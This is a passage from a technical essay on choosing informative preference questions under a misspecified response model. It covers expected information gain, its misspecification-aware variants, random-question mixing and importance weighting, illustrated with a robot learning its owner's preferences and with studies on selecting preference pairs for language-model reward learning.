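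In the simulations of preference noise, a person's weights were redrawn around their average before every answer. Both active methods then did about as well as random questions at almost every noise level, probably partly because people's answers were much noisier than under response noise. If the features take each value from 1 to 10 equally often, the same noise setting produces errors in the utility difference about four times as large under preference noise as under response noise. With ten features and a noise setting of 2, people would go against their average preference on about 8% of random questions under response noise and about 26% under preference noise.

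The shape of the noise probably matters too. Preference noise grows with the differences between the options, as in the earlier example with one and four attributes, so a Bayesian questioner that assumes response noise will overrate pairs with large differences. Separating this effect from that of the amount of noise would require repeating the comparison with equal error rates.

### Poor uncertainty estimates in reward learning

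Researchers who train AI systems have run similar comparisons, but a wrong response model is rarely the best explanation for their results. Shin, Dragan and Brown's *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) is an early example. Their system learned a reward function from a simulated person's choices between short recordings of behaviour, such as a ball moving through a maze. It then learned to act from the recordings alone. The simulated person always chose the recording with the higher true reward.

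The system used the Bradley–Terry model with a neural network as the utility function, so it couldn't calculate its uncertainty exactly. The researchers tried two common approximations, ensembles and dropout. For the ensemble, they trained several networks from different starting points and measured how much the networks disagreed. For dropout, they ran one network many times with different parts randomly switched off. With each approximation, they chose questions either by information gain or by disagreement, a simpler measure of how evenly the predictions are split.

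Information gain scored higher than random questions on 10 of the 16 tasks when uncertainty was estimated with an ensemble, and on 6 when it was estimated with dropout. In the smaller of two mazes, the ensemble version reached 89.2% of the performance possible with the true reward, compared with 78.2% for random questions and 61.3% for the dropout version. The answers, the response model and the selection criterion were the same for both versions, which suggests that the quality of the uncertainty estimates caused the difference.

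On most of the 16 tasks, an agent could do about as well with a meaningless constant reward, so the choice of questions hardly mattered. On the five tasks where the researchers found that the reward did matter, information gain beat random questions three times with an ensemble and never with dropout. Ensemble disagreement beat random questions on four of the five. The exception was a traffic-merging task, where random questions scored 110.1 and disagreement scored 89.0, although the paper's discussion claims that disagreement won on all five. Each figure averages only three runs, so small differences mean little. In a pilot with six real people, ensemble disagreement also gave the best results on a maze task.

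### Choosing pairs for language models

Developers of language models often have a model write several responses to a prompt, then ask a person or another model which of two is better. They can use the answers to train a reward model, which scores responses, or to adjust the language model directly. A common direct method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. Both approaches require choosing which pairs to ask about.

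The strongest result for active selection comes from Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). A language model with nine billion parameters generated 16 responses to each prompt. For each question, the system chose the pair of responses whose predicted choice probability had the highest variance across 100 small reward networks. With fewer than 20,000 answers, it matched a conventional method that used 200,000.

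Much of that tenfold saving may not come from the choice of pairs. The conventional method collected all its responses from the original model, while the new system kept improving the model and collected new responses as it went. A fairer comparison is with a version that also updated continuously but picked two of the 16 responses at random. Active selection did better than this version too.

The simulated raters drew their answers from the Bradley–Terry formula, which the learner also assumed. Their preferences came from a much larger reward model trained on real human feedback, so the learner may not have been able to represent them exactly. The result is good evidence that active selection can work at scale when the choice rule is right, even if the utility function is only approximately right. The experiment didn't test raters who tire, make careless mistakes or use another rule.

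*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a null result. The researchers trained four language models with up to seven billion parameters, using 10,000 examples in each setting and three runs of each version. Their active method chose the prompts on which the model was least certain what to write, then the pairs of responses to those prompts with the largest predicted difference in quality. Judges compared the trained models with the versions from before preference training. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 comparisons. With GPT-5 as the judge, for example, its win rate was 54.7%, compared with 49.0% for active selection.

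Active selection also took about 20 times as long for each round of questions and training. Its one possible benefit was preventing occasional collapses. When the researchers trained the model Gemma-2B to be harmless with one of the judges, random selection lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 9.55 percentage points, while active selection left it almost unchanged. The random runs varied widely, so this average depends heavily on a few bad ones.

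Oh and colleagues suggest that these models already have most of the knowledge they need and that random pairs of their responses are varied enough to supply the rest. If the data are that redundant, no selection method could gain much. The criterion may also explain the result. When a pair has a large predicted difference, the system already predicts the answer confidently, so EIG would usually give the pair a low score. The study didn't test EIG or vary the response model.

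Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) give some support to this second explanation in *ActiveDPO*. They chose 50 pairs at a time from 3,000 candidates and tested three language models on summarising posts and answering questions. An earlier active method, on which Oh and colleagues based theirs, also favours pairs with large predicted differences. It did worse than random selection on Llama-2. Lin and colleagues think that such pairs help at first, when many of the system's confident predictions are wrong, but become redundant once most of those predictions are right. Their method selects pairs that would change the model in directions that earlier pairs have not covered, and it consistently led to higher rewards than random selection.

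This study also took its answers from a reward model, so it does not test the effect of real people's errors. Lin and colleagues expect the differences between selection methods to shrink on very noisy data and with larger models.

### Informative about what?

A pair of responses may be informative about preferences but still be poor training data. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used 30 language models to write responses to about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, they selected one pair and had another language model judge it. They used the same judgments both to fine-tune a language model with DPO and to train a reward model.

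| How the pairs were selected | Gain from fine-tuning | Gain in reward modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain preference | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |

The gains are relative to starting scores of 0.506 and 0.290. The researchers count a difference as significant if it is at least 0.008 for fine-tuning and 0.02 for reward modelling. By that standard, the most uncertain pairs were worse than random ones for fine-tuning and about as good for reward modelling.

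Melikidze and colleagues explain the fine-tuning results by arguing that a model learns more from a good response paired with a bad one than from two that are almost equally good. Methods that looked for large differences in quality did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random selection did with 60,000. Two differences in method may explain why this appears to conflict with the finding about large predicted differences in *ActiveDPO*. The new methods also take uncertainty into account, and they chose from the responses of 30 models of very different quality instead of several responses from one model.

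One explanation for these results is that the most uncertain pairs are useful for learning which responses are better but less useful for teaching a model to write them. Another is unreliable answers, as in the earlier choice between questions A and B, where a robot with too high a β asked about close calls that its owner couldn't answer reliably. Melikidze and colleagues do suggest that large differences give a less noisy signal, which fits the second explanation. But the first seems more likely, because if unreliable answers were the main problem, we would expect the reward model to suffer too, and it didn't. The study didn't vary the judge's reliability or the assumed response model, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

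The number of answers available may also affect which method is best. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025), a method based on overall rankings gave more stable reward estimates than random pairs when answers were virtually unlimited. When few answers are available, the paper favours a method that uses information gain. The paper uses the Bradley–Terry model throughout, so it also doesn't show what happens when that model is wrong.

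### When active questioning kept its advantage

In the preference simulations, information-optimal questions outperformed random ones when the utility function had the right form or was close to it, such as when it missed only a few interactions among many features. They kept this advantage when answers contained mistakes, as long as the typical size of the mistakes was the same on every question. In the food simulations by Canal and colleagues, they also kept it when the noise shape was somewhat wrong but the overall noise level was realistic. A change in preferences mattered less if it was small, or if it came early and there were few features.

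In AI training, success also depended on uncertainty estimates good enough to identify informative questions and on candidates that differed enough for selection to matter. The system also had to choose questions that were informative for its actual purpose.

Even with a wrong model, information-optimal questions can be better than random ones in a short session. In the x² example, an answer at x = 1 gives three times as much information about the slope as an evenly spread one does on average. This helps while noise causes most of the error, but asking more questions doesn't remove the bias. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, asking at x = 1 gives better predictions over the whole range for up to about 32 questions, and evenly spread questions are better after that. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the crossover comes after about 8 questions. With 0.1, evenly spread questions are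 better from the start. A robot could estimate the noise by repeating a few questions, but to calculate the crossover it would also need to know how wrong its model is.

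## Can questions be chosen to suit several response models?

A robot that doesn't know how reliable its owner is can give weights to several response models and look for a question that does reasonably well under all of them, instead of picking one β first.

In the earlier example, question A (the close call) was worth 0.72 bits at a β of 10 and 0.016 at a β of 1, while question B (the clear choice) was worth 0.61 and 0.41. If the robot gives both values of β equal weight, A averages 0.37 bits and B averages 0.51, so it asks B. By asking B instead of A, it loses about 0.11 bits if β is 10 and gains about 0.40 if β is 1.

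### Three things to average

There are at least three ways to turn a list of models into a score, and it isn't always clear which one a paper uses.

- Average EIG is the score just used. The robot calculates the EIG separately under each model and averages the results.
- Preference EIG treats the model as one more unknown and counts only what the answer reveals about the preferences. The robot averages the models' predictions first and then calculates a single EIG.
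- Joint EIG counts what the answer reveals about the preferences and the model together. Statisticians call it total entropy.

| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Average EIG | 0.37 bits | 0.51 bits |
| Preference EIG | 0.21 bits | 0.49 bits |
| Joint EIG | 0.37 bits | 0.51 bits |

Average EIG is never below preference EIG if the robot's beliefs about the preferences and the model are independent before the question. To see why, suppose that somebody tells the robot the right model as well as the owner's answer. The total information about the preferences doesn't depend on which it hears first, so

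I(w; model) + average EIG = preference EIG + I(w; model | answer)

Here w stands for the preferences, and I(w; model) is the information that knowing the right model gives about them, which is zero because the two are independent. The last term is the information that knowing the model would add once the robot has the answer, and it can't be negative. Average EIG therefore equals preference EIG plus this last term. On question A it is 0.16 bits, because an answer with a 95% chance of being right is much more informative than one with a 57% chance.

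Without independence, the order can reverse. Suppose the robot is sure that careful owners have a β of 10 and hurried owners a β of 1. Knowing the model would then tell the robot the owner's preferences, so there is nothing left to learn under either model and average EIG is zero for every question. But the robot doesn't know which model applies, so the answer to A would still give it 0.26 bits of information about the owner.

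B is the better question by all three scores when the weights are equal. If the robot puts 80% of the weight on a β of 10, A has a slightly higher average EIG (0.58 bits against 0.57), but B still has a higher preference EIG (0.55 against 0.46). A overtakes B on average EIG when the weight on a β of 10 reaches about 78%, and on preference EIG at about 90%.

A robot that has to learn its owner's preferences without being given β should use preference EIG, because average EIG assumes the robot will know β. Joint EIG has the drawback described earlier for nuisance parameters, since it can favor questions that reveal the owner's reliability rather than their preferences. Joint EIG is more attractive when something other than β may be wrong in the response model.

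If the robot also updates with the averaged predictions, each answer shifts its beliefs less. It now expects the right answer to B 97.6% of the time, so an answer to B multiplies the odds by about 41 instead of ten trillion. Adding a second β to the list has much the same effect here as adding a slip rate.

### Surveys designed for more than one model

Market and transport researchers write a survey before they know which statistical model they will fit to the answers, and a survey that suits one model may suit another badly. This gave them a practical reason to average over models. In *Incorporating model uncertainty into the generation of efficient stated choice experiments*, Rose, Scarpa and Bliemer (2008) designed a survey of 16 questions with five possible models in mind. Each question offered two options, described by four attributes, and the choice of taking neither.

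The simplest of the five was the ordinary logistic model with the same weights for everyone. Two others used random weights, either fixed for each person or redrawn for every answer. Redrawing them for every answer is the preference noise of the earlier simulations. The last two added a random error shared by the two options, again either fixed for each person or redrawn for every answer.

The researchers scored each survey by its D-error, which summarises how uncertain the estimated weights are expected to be, so lower is better. The D-error is the determinant of the estimates' covariance matrix, raised to the power of one over the number of parameters. The researchers made one survey for each model and three more that minimised a weighted average of the five D-errors.

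Each survey designed for a single model had the lowest D-error under that model, but under its worst model its D-error was 39% to 78% above the lowest achieved. The survey that weighted all five models equally had a D-error 32% above the lowest under its worst model and 3% to 12% above it under the other four.

Under the model with a shared error redrawn for every answer, researchers would need at least 80 people to get statistically significant estimates from the survey made for that model, 96 from the equally weighted survey and 167 from the survey made for the ordinary logistic model. But averaging hardly helped under the model with redrawn weights, where the equally weighted survey required 194 people, compared with 205 for the ordinary logistic survey and 147 for the one made for that model.

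Rose and colleagues also simulated answers and measured how far the estimates were from the true weights. One of the models included in the average assumed that each person had fixed weights that differed from other people's. With 500 respondents, the equally weighted survey had about four times the squared error of the survey specialised for that model. A survey with a low average D-error can therefore still estimate the weights poorly under one of the models. The study covers a single case, with one set of assumed weights per model.

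Averaging was also slow. Scoring one candidate survey took about 400 seconds on a laptop of the time, compared with 0.0015 seconds for the ordinary logistic model, mostly because the models with fixed individual weights required large simulated samples. A robot that averages over two values of β, by contrast, only has to do its usual calculation twice.

### Utility and regret

The models on the list can also disagree about how people decide. In *regret minimisation*, a person compares each option with every other one, attribute by attribute, and adds up the shortfalls:

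regret(i) = Σⱼ Σₗ max(0, wₗ(jₗ − iₗ))

The sums run over the other options j and the features l. The person then tends to choose the option with the least regret.

If three flats score 0 and 10, 5 and 5, and 10 and 0 on rent and location, with equal weights, each has a utility of 10, so a utility maximiser would be indifferent. Their regrets are 15, 10 and 15, so a regret minimiser would favour the second flat. People often favour compromises like this, which is one reason researchers use the regret model.

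Van Cranenburgh, Rose and Chorus (2018), in *On the robustness of efficient experimental designs towards the underlying decision rule*, found that surveys designed for utility maximisers can be highly inefficient for regret minimisers, and vice versa. They proposed averaging the D-errors for the two rules. Van Cranenburgh and Collins (2019), in *New software tools for creating stated choice experimental designs efficient for regret*, measured the loss of efficiency for a survey about travelling by bus, train or car. They tried seven weightings of the two rules and ran a 12-hour search 15 times for each weighting.

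Surveys designed only for regret had a D-error almost 20% higher under the utility model than surveys designed for utility. When surveys designed for utility were evaluated under the regret model, the loss was more than a third. One compromise survey came within 3% of the best survey for utility and 7% of the best for regret. It was a particularly good one of the 45 compromises, so a typical search would do somewhat worse, but covering both rules still seems to sacrifice little efficiency. These efficiencies are calculated, and no real travellers answered the surveys.

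When a robot asks about two options at a time, the regret and utility rules predict the same answers. If one of two flats is worse on location by 5, the other is better by 5, so the difference in regret equals the difference in utility. No choice of pairs can therefore favour one rule over the other. Their predictions can differ once the robot offers three or more options. A list of models for pairwise questions would be more useful if it included rules such as always choosing the cheapest option.

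Averaging also can't handle the possibility that the questions influence which rule people use. When van Cranenburgh and colleagues gave the same people both kinds of survey, the utility model fitted best on the survey designed for utility and the regret model on the survey designed for regret. If this result holds up, a robot that started out believing in one rule could collect answers that seem to confirm it.

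### Choosing under one model and updating under another

So far, the robot has used the same list of models to choose the question and to interpret the answer, but it could use different models for each. In *Bayesian decision-theoretic design of experiments under an alternative model*, Overstall and McGree (2022) separate the fitted model, which the analyst will use on the data, from a designer model, which is used to generate imagined data for scoring a design. The designer model can be more realistic than the fitted one, or simpler if that makes it easier to specify a sensible prior.

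Separating the designer model from the fitted model changes how a design should be scored. In the usual approach, we can score a design by the error in the parameter estimates or by the analyst's reported uncertainty after seeing the data, because the two agree on average. With two models, they no longer agree. In one of Overstall and McGree's examples, the fitted model is a curve with a systematic error, which the designer model allows for. The best designs looked like a compromise between the usual optimal design and one that spreads its points over the whole range.

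Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, give a measure of information for this situation, the Expected General Information Gain (EGIG). For preference questions, it is

EGIG = average of log₂( m(answer | w) / m(answer) )

where m is the robot's model, with its parameters other than w averaged out. The average runs over the preferences and answers that the true model produces. By Bayes' rule, the ratio is the factor by which the robot's update multiplies the probability of the true preferences. If m is right, EGIG equals the ordinary EIG. If m is wrong, EGIG can be negative, which means that the robot would on average have been better off with its old belief.

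If the robot assumes a β of 10 but its owner's β is 1, it expects to gain 0.72 bits from question A. The question's EGIG is actually −0.91, the loss calculated earlier for this overconfident robot.

Question B is worse for this robot, although it looked like the solution earlier. The robot gains 0.61 bits on average from a right answer, but loses about 41 bits from a wrong one, which leaves it practically certain of something false. The owner answers wrongly less than 5% of the time, but that is enough to bring the average down to −1.36 bits.

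The table gives the EGIG for three ways of updating.

| β used in the update | A, true β = 1 | B, true β = 1 | A, true β = 10 | B, true β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.91 | −1.36 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Equal mixture of 10 and 1 | −0.11 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

Switching from A to B helps only if the update changes as well. With the mixture, B yields nearly all the available information whichever β is true. Preference EIG is the average of the mixture's results in the table over the two possible values of β, which gives 0.21 bits for A and 0.49 for B.

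In *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) split the loss from any fixed rule for using the data into the loss that remains after a correct update and the extra loss from using the rule instead. With a logarithmic score, the extra loss is the average divergence between the correct posterior and the one the rule reports. This explains B's poor result, because question B contains 0.41 bits of information but the wrong update adds 1.77 bits of loss. Question A contains only 0.016 bits, but the wrong update adds less loss, 0.93 bits.

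A robot whose update can't be changed should therefore ask neither question, but it could still learn from a much clearer choice. With the same 15/85 split and a utility difference of 6, the owner would make a mistake only 0.25% of the time, and the robot would gain about 0.40 bits despite being far too confident. It would break even at a difference of about 4.7. Choosing questions well can therefore partly make up for a bad update, but only if the score used to choose them accounts for that update.

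Iqbal and Rainforth tested this idea in a simulation where a manufacturer inspects a batch of goods to persuade a sceptical buyer. The buyer starts with different beliefs from the manufacturer, suspects four of the batch's 16 zones, and accepts the batch only if at least 80% sure that it is good. A policy trained on the buyer's actual rule had an average loss of 0.265. The best policy that ignored the rule had a loss of 0.414, and random inspection had a loss of 0.524. Another policy chose inspections and stopping times to suit the manufacturer's own beliefs. Its loss was 0.648, worse than random inspection, because it usually stopped before the buyer was convinced.

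A robot's designer knows the robot's rule, just as the manufacturer knew the buyer's, but doesn't know the owner's true response model, which is also needed to calculate EGIG. Catanach and Das suggest calculating EGIG for a set of plausible models, or measuring how quickly it changes as the true model departs from the assumed one. They tried the second approach when choosing an extra sensor for a model of an F-16 aircraft. EGIG's sensitivity to such departures varied by about a factor of four between possible sensors, much more than the EIG did, so choosing a sensor with slightly lower EIG could make the result considerably more robust.

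### When better information makes things worse

More information can leave someone worse off if their model is wrong. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell defined one experiment as more informative than another if adding noise to the first experiment's results could reproduce the second's. He proved that, with a finite number of possible truths, a Bayesian who has the right model never does worse on average with the more informative experiment, whatever decision they face. Researchers call this property Blackwell monotonicity and usually expect any sensible measure of information to have it.

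*On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment* (Callahan and Catanach, 2026) shows that the property fails when the model or the inference is wrong. The experiments ranked as most informative can then strengthen a bias and produce confident, incorrect conclusions. The robot with the wrong β is a simple example. Asking nothing is equivalent to asking question A and replacing the answer with pure noise, so asking A is more informative in Blackwell's sense. Yet asking A leaves the robot 0.91 bits worse off than asking nothing.

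EGIG measures this harm, so it can't satisfy Blackwell monotonicity. Callahan and Catanach therefore propose a more general set of axioms for experiments with a wrong model, dropping the requirement that more information must help. They prove that EGIG satisfies these axioms as a measure that penalises errors in the inference, and they derive a second measure that penalises errors in the model instead.

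Iqbal and Rainforth found the exact condition under which more information can do harm. It depends on how the expected loss from the robot's rule varies with the correct posterior, the belief that a correct update would reach. If this loss is a concave function of the posterior, meaning that its graph never dips below a straight line between two of its points, more information never hurts on average. If it isn't concave, there is always some pair of experiments in which the more informative one is worse. The result assumes a finite number of possible truths and a rule that depends only on the correct posterior.

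The robot that assumes a β of 10 when the true value is 1 fits this condition if it starts from even odds, because its log-odds are always ten times what they should be. Its expected loss is 1 bit when the correct belief is 50%, and 1.9 bits at 57%, where a typical answer to A should leave it. The loss peaks at about 4 bits when the correct belief is 78% and falls to zero only as the correct belief approaches certainty. Because the loss has a local minimum at 50%, a question that moves the correct belief slightly in either direction increases the expected loss. A question that moves it almost to certainty gets past the peak on either side, which is why the very clear choice helped.

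So the robot can't solve the problem by measuring its uncertainty differently. Iqbal and Rainforth prove that when the curve isn't concave, no criterion based on expected remaining uncertainty, including EIG, ranks all experiments correctly for the rule. But they also show that averaging over several rules can make the combined curve concave even when none of the separate curves is.

*Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023), an economics paper on people who don't follow Bayes' rule, points out that underreacting to evidence can violate Blackwell's guarantee, as overconfidence can, because someone who underreacts may fail to take advantage of extra information. For the robot, though, underreaction does less harm than overconfidence. In the table above, assuming a β of 1 when the truth was 10 reduced the information from B from 0.61 bits to 0.55, and it never made the robot's belief worse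 than before.

### Questions that expose a wrong model

Instead of tolerating an error in the model, a robot can look for it. Catanach and Das propose a criterion called Expected Discriminatory Information (EDI), which is the divergence between the answers that the true model would produce and the answers that the assumed model predicts:

EDI = D( true distribution of answers ‖ predicted distribution of answers )

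An EDI of 1 bit means that the data typically double the odds in favour of the true model.

A single answer to question A has an EDI of zero if the robot assumes a β of 10 and the true β is 1. Both models give each option a probability of one half, since the robot doesn't know which one the owner prefers. A single answer to B has an EDI of only 0.006 bits. Asking the same question twice gives a much higher EDI, because the models predict different probabilities that the second answer will contradict the first. Two answers to A have an EDI of 0.77 bits, and two answers to B have 3.4 bits. The figure for B comes almost entirely from the 9% of cases in which the owner contradicts the first answer, to which the model with a β of 10 gives almost no probability.

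Repeating a question doesn't reveal every error. In the clearance example, the robot had settled on half a second per centimetre, which predicted the answers about 40 centimetres perfectly, however often it asked. Against a rival model with diminishing returns, the 40-centimetre question has an EDI of zero at this stage, while the 10-centimetre question has an EDI of 0.67 bits. Ten answers to the 10-centimetre question would typically multiply the odds in favour of the rival by about 100.

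Ordinary EIG gives the robot no reason to ask that question, because the robot is already sure of the weight. Joint EIG does give it a reason, as long as the rival response model is among the candidates. If the robot gave the curved model a 10% chance, the question about 10 centimetres would have an expected information gain of about 0.06 bits, and the question about 40 centimetres would have none.

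Looking for model errors usually means giving up some information about the parameters. Catanach and Das illustrate this with a weight on a spring, attached to a hidden second weight. Measuring only the first weight's velocity gave the most information about its motion under the assumed one-weight model. A sensor that mixed position and velocity gave less information but revealed the second weight better. They leave the balance to the designer, whose choice would depend on how likely a serious error is and how many questions remain. With 20 questions, a robot might reasonably use two or three for checks, though none of these studies tested such a rule with people.

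### What if none of the models is right?

Even a list of five response models may not include the true one. *Misspecification in Statistical Models* (2026), a set of notes on the subject, calls it obvious that we should expect a model to be well specified in very few situations. The proofs about average and preference EIG only describe what the robot should expect if one of its models is true.

One reply is that the list doesn't need to contain the truth if its predictions are close enough. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the owner gives the wrong answer 5% of the time on every question. A robot with an equal mixture of β = 10 and β = 1 would ask B and gain 0.39 of the 0.40 bits available from B. It would have gained more by asking A, 0.53 bits, but it still learns something useful. A robot certain that β is 10 would be luckier. It would ask A, where its assumed error rate is almost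 exactly right, and gain 0.71 bits. But the first time it asked B, its expected loss would be 1.47 bits.

Averaging has limits, as the same owner shows. Suppose the robot repeats questions and uses the contradictions to decide which β is right. A β of 10 predicts a 5% error rate on A, and a β of 1 predicts the same rate on B, so the robot would become confident in whichever value fits the questions it has been asking. If it mostly asks B, it will conclude that its owner's β is 1 and that close calls are not worth asking about, even though this owner answers them just as reliably. Averaging protects the robot while it is unsure which model to believe, but the protection weakens as the weight moves to a single model.

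The models also have to differ in the assumption that might be wrong. In the example with the wine glasses, ten extra values of β would have changed nothing, because each centimetre would still have had equal value in every model. A short list with one curved utility function, one slip rate and one extra feature would probably be more useful than a long list of noise levels. Choosing such a list takes some knowledge of how people answer, which a robot can't get from the EIG formula.

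No list of response models is long enough to remove all risk. Kornemann (2026), in *Robustly Non-Harmful Information for Biased Learners*, studies how to inform someone who also learns from other sources and misunderstands them. For any true set of sources and any new source, some misunderstanding makes the new information harmful. Even an informer who knows everything about the real sources can't rule out harm without also knowing how the learner perceives them.

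A robot's designer has the advantage of having written the update rule, so they can simulate it. They can test the rule on simulated owners who make mistakes, ignore a feature or change their minds, and calculate the EGIG in each case. These tests can include kinds of owner that the robot's own list leaves out. If a question has a high EIG but a negative EGIG for several believable owners, the designer has good reason to change the update rule before the robot asks that question.

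## Do random questions protect, and how many are needed?

Mixing in random questions doesn't require a list of response models, while averaging over models helps only if one of them is close to the truth. With probability ε, the robot draws its next question at random from the target distribution, which is the mix of choices it will face when it uses what it has learned. Otherwise it asks the question with the highest EIG. Here ε is the share of random questions, not a slip rate.

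If t(x) is the share of question x in the target distribution and h(x) is its share among the EIG choices, the design distribution is

g(x) = ε · t(x) + (1 − ε) · h(x)

The second term can't be negative, so g(x) is at least ε · t(x), which means that

t(x) / g(x) ≤ 1/ε

for every question. With an ε of 0.2, a type of choice that makes up 10% of the robot's future decisions will make up at least 2% of its questions. EIG alone gives no such guarantee. In the clearance example, the robot never asked about 10 centimetres at all.

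The guarantee is about long-run shares, but a session may have only 20 questions. If ε is 0.05, there is a 36% chance that none of them is random. The robot can avoid this by asking a random question at fixed intervals, but one or two random questions still can't cover many types of choice.

### What the 1/ε guarantee is worth

The average error on the target distribution equals the average over the questions asked, with each error multiplied by t(x)/g(x). Since that ratio is at most 1/ε, the target error is at most 1/ε times the error on the questions asked. Tang and colleagues use this step in a theorem about squared error. With high probability,

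target error ≤ C · (B² + K/n + interaction)

C is the largest value of t(x)/g(x), so it is at most 1/ε when the robot mixes in random questions. B is the best-fitting model's largest error on any question, and n is the number of answers. K depends on the range of the answers, the number of candidate models and the required confidence. The interaction term depends on how the model's errors combine with the errors in the estimate.

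More answers shrink K/n but leave B² unchanged, and C multiplies both. Under this bound, an unrepresentative set of questions increases the error that a wrong model can cause. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) named this effect misspecification amplification.

The bound can be far above the actual error. In the x² example, where a system fits a straight line to a curve and EIG puts every question at x = 1, an ε of 0.2 gives a C of 5. With unlimited answers, the theorem then guarantees an error below about 0.77, while the actual error is 0.030. Without random questions, C is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing, but the actual error is still only 0.033. Random questions therefore improve the guarantee much more than the estimate. Tang and colleagues leave the tightness of the bound to later work.

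### Why a few random questions change so little

The table shows the fitted slope in the x² example as the share of random questions grows. The excess error is the part of the error that comes from the choice of questions, so it is zero at the best slope of 0.75.

| Share of random questions | Fitted slope b | Excess error removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 20% | 0.98 | 15% |
| 50% | 0.94 | 44% |
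| 80% | 0.86 | 82% |
| 100% | 0.75 | 100% |

About 55% of the robot's questions would have to be random to remove half of the excess error, because each answer influences the slope in proportion to x². An answer at x = 1 has an influence of 1, and a random answer's influence averages one third. When 20% of the questions are random, they have only about 8% of the total influence.

This problem is not limited to straight lines. EIG selects the questions whose answers should change the belief most, so an answer to a random question usually influences the belief less than an answer to a selected one.

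The clearance example is more extreme. The robot settles on one second per centimetre only if it asks about 10 centimetres more than eight times as often as it asks about 40. Even if every choice it will face is about 10 centimetres, and so every random question is too, ε has to be above 89%.

### Reweighting the answers

The robot can also correct for its choice of questions afterwards by weighting each answer by t(x)/g(x), a method called importance weighting. Answers to questions it asked too often then count for less than answers to questions it asked too rarely. As the number of answers grows, the weighted estimate approaches the best-fitting parameter for the target distribution, even if the model is wrong.

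In the x² example, weighting restores the slope of 0.75 for any ε above zero by discarding every question that EIG chose. Those questions are all at exactly x = 1, and a single point has zero probability under the evenly spread target, so their weight is zero. With 100 questions and an ε of 0.2, the estimate uses only about 20 of the answers.

Whether weighting helps depends on the noise. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, it reduces the excess error after 100 questions from about 0.018 to 0.001. With a standard deviation of 1, it raises the excess error from about 0.02 to 0.05, because 20 answers that noisy are too few to estimate the slope well.

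Most of the loss occurs because EIG always picks a single question. Suppose there are 200 equally common questions and ε is 0.2. EIG's pick has an 80.1% chance of being asked next and a target share of 0.5%, so its weight is about 0.006. Any other question has a weight of 5. One random answer therefore counts as much as about 800 chosen ones, and the robot would do about as well using only the random answers.

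In the x² example, the system could use fewer questions by drawing x at random with probability proportional to x, which favors large values but still includes small ones. With importance weights, the slope is again 0.75, and the system needs about a quarter fewer questions than with an evenly spread design to reach the same precision. This gain is much smaller than the threefold gain EIG seems to offer.

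In *Active Learning for Misspecified Models*, Sugiyama (2005) tested weighting with this kind of softer choice. The learner fitted a quadratic curve to 100 noisy answers, but the true curve also had a cubic term of varying size. Two versions of the learner drew their questions from a bell curve with the same centre as the target distribution. The first chose the bell curve's width by assuming the model was correct, and fitted the quadratic without weights. The second chose the width to suit a weighted fit. A third version drew its questions from the target distribution. The table gives the average error, multiplied by 1,000.

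| | No cubic term | Small cubic term (0.04) | Large cubic term (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised questions, no weights | 1.34 | 3.27 | 303 |
| Optimised questions, weighted | 1.99 | 2.02 | 5.94 |
| Random questions, no weights | 2.60 | 2.62 | 6.87 |

Weighting made the error about 50% larger than necessary when the model was correct, but the unweighted method did about 50 times worse than the weighted one when the model was badly wrong. Even the small cubic term, hardly visible on a graph of the curve, was enough to make the unweighted method worse than random questions.

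The weighted method also beat random selection on eight more realistic data sets, usually by a modest margin. The unweighted method was no better than random on five of them. Sugiyama notes that the theory behind the weighted method requires an approximately correct model. If the model is completely wrong, even the best choice of questions won't lead to good predictions.

These experiments used numerical answers. Bach's *Active learning for misspecified generalized linear models* (2006) covers a broader class of models, including logistic regression, which can model choices between two options. Bach shows that importance weights also remove active learning bias in these models but can have high variance. The algorithm therefore limits the variance of the weights when it chooses a question, and after each answer it searches for the best compromise between the current weights and full importance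 weights. However, when questions depend on earlier answers, Bach proves the main result only for a correct model.

There may also be little bias to remove. Sloman and colleagues, citing Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), note that active learning bias doesn't always appear in practice. When it doesn't, weighting adds variance for no benefit.

Weights can also make a robot overconfident if it keeps a probability distribution over preferences. The usual method raises the likelihood of an answer to the power of its weight, so an answer with a weight of 5 counts as five identical answers. Four random answers with this weight would make the robot as confident as 20 answers should. Multiplying every weight by ε fixes this, because no weight can then exceed 1. The result is a form of tempered posterior, a belief update in which each answer counts for less than it normally would. The new weight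 is the probability that a question came from the random draw, given that the robot asked it.

### Is a representative mix enough?

Tang and colleagues argue that it isn't. They split the error on the target distribution into three parts:

- The misspecification bias is the error of the best-fitting model. No choice of questions can reduce it.
- The estimation bias is the distance between the best-fitting model and the one the learner has actually reached.
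- The third part is an interaction, which is negative when the first two errors point in opposite directions and positive when they point the same way.

Suppose the owner would wait 10 seconds for some clearance, and the best-fitting model predicts 7. If the robot currently predicts 9, its squared error is 1, which is the sum of 9 for the misspecification, 4 for the estimation and −12 for the interaction. If it predicts 5, the first two terms stay the same, but the interaction is +12 and the squared error is 25. Tang and colleagues call the first case de-amplification and the second amplification. In a linear regression such as the x² example, the interactions cancel out over the target distribution, but in non-linear models they generally don't.

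They propose two criteria based on this analysis. The first, R-I, looks for questions that are both representative and informative:

R-I = EIG · (1 − λ · new distance / old distance)

The distances measure how far the set of questions is from the target distribution, with and without the candidate question. If λ is 0, the score is the ordinary EIG. If λ is 1, a question gets a positive score only if it brings the set closer to the target.

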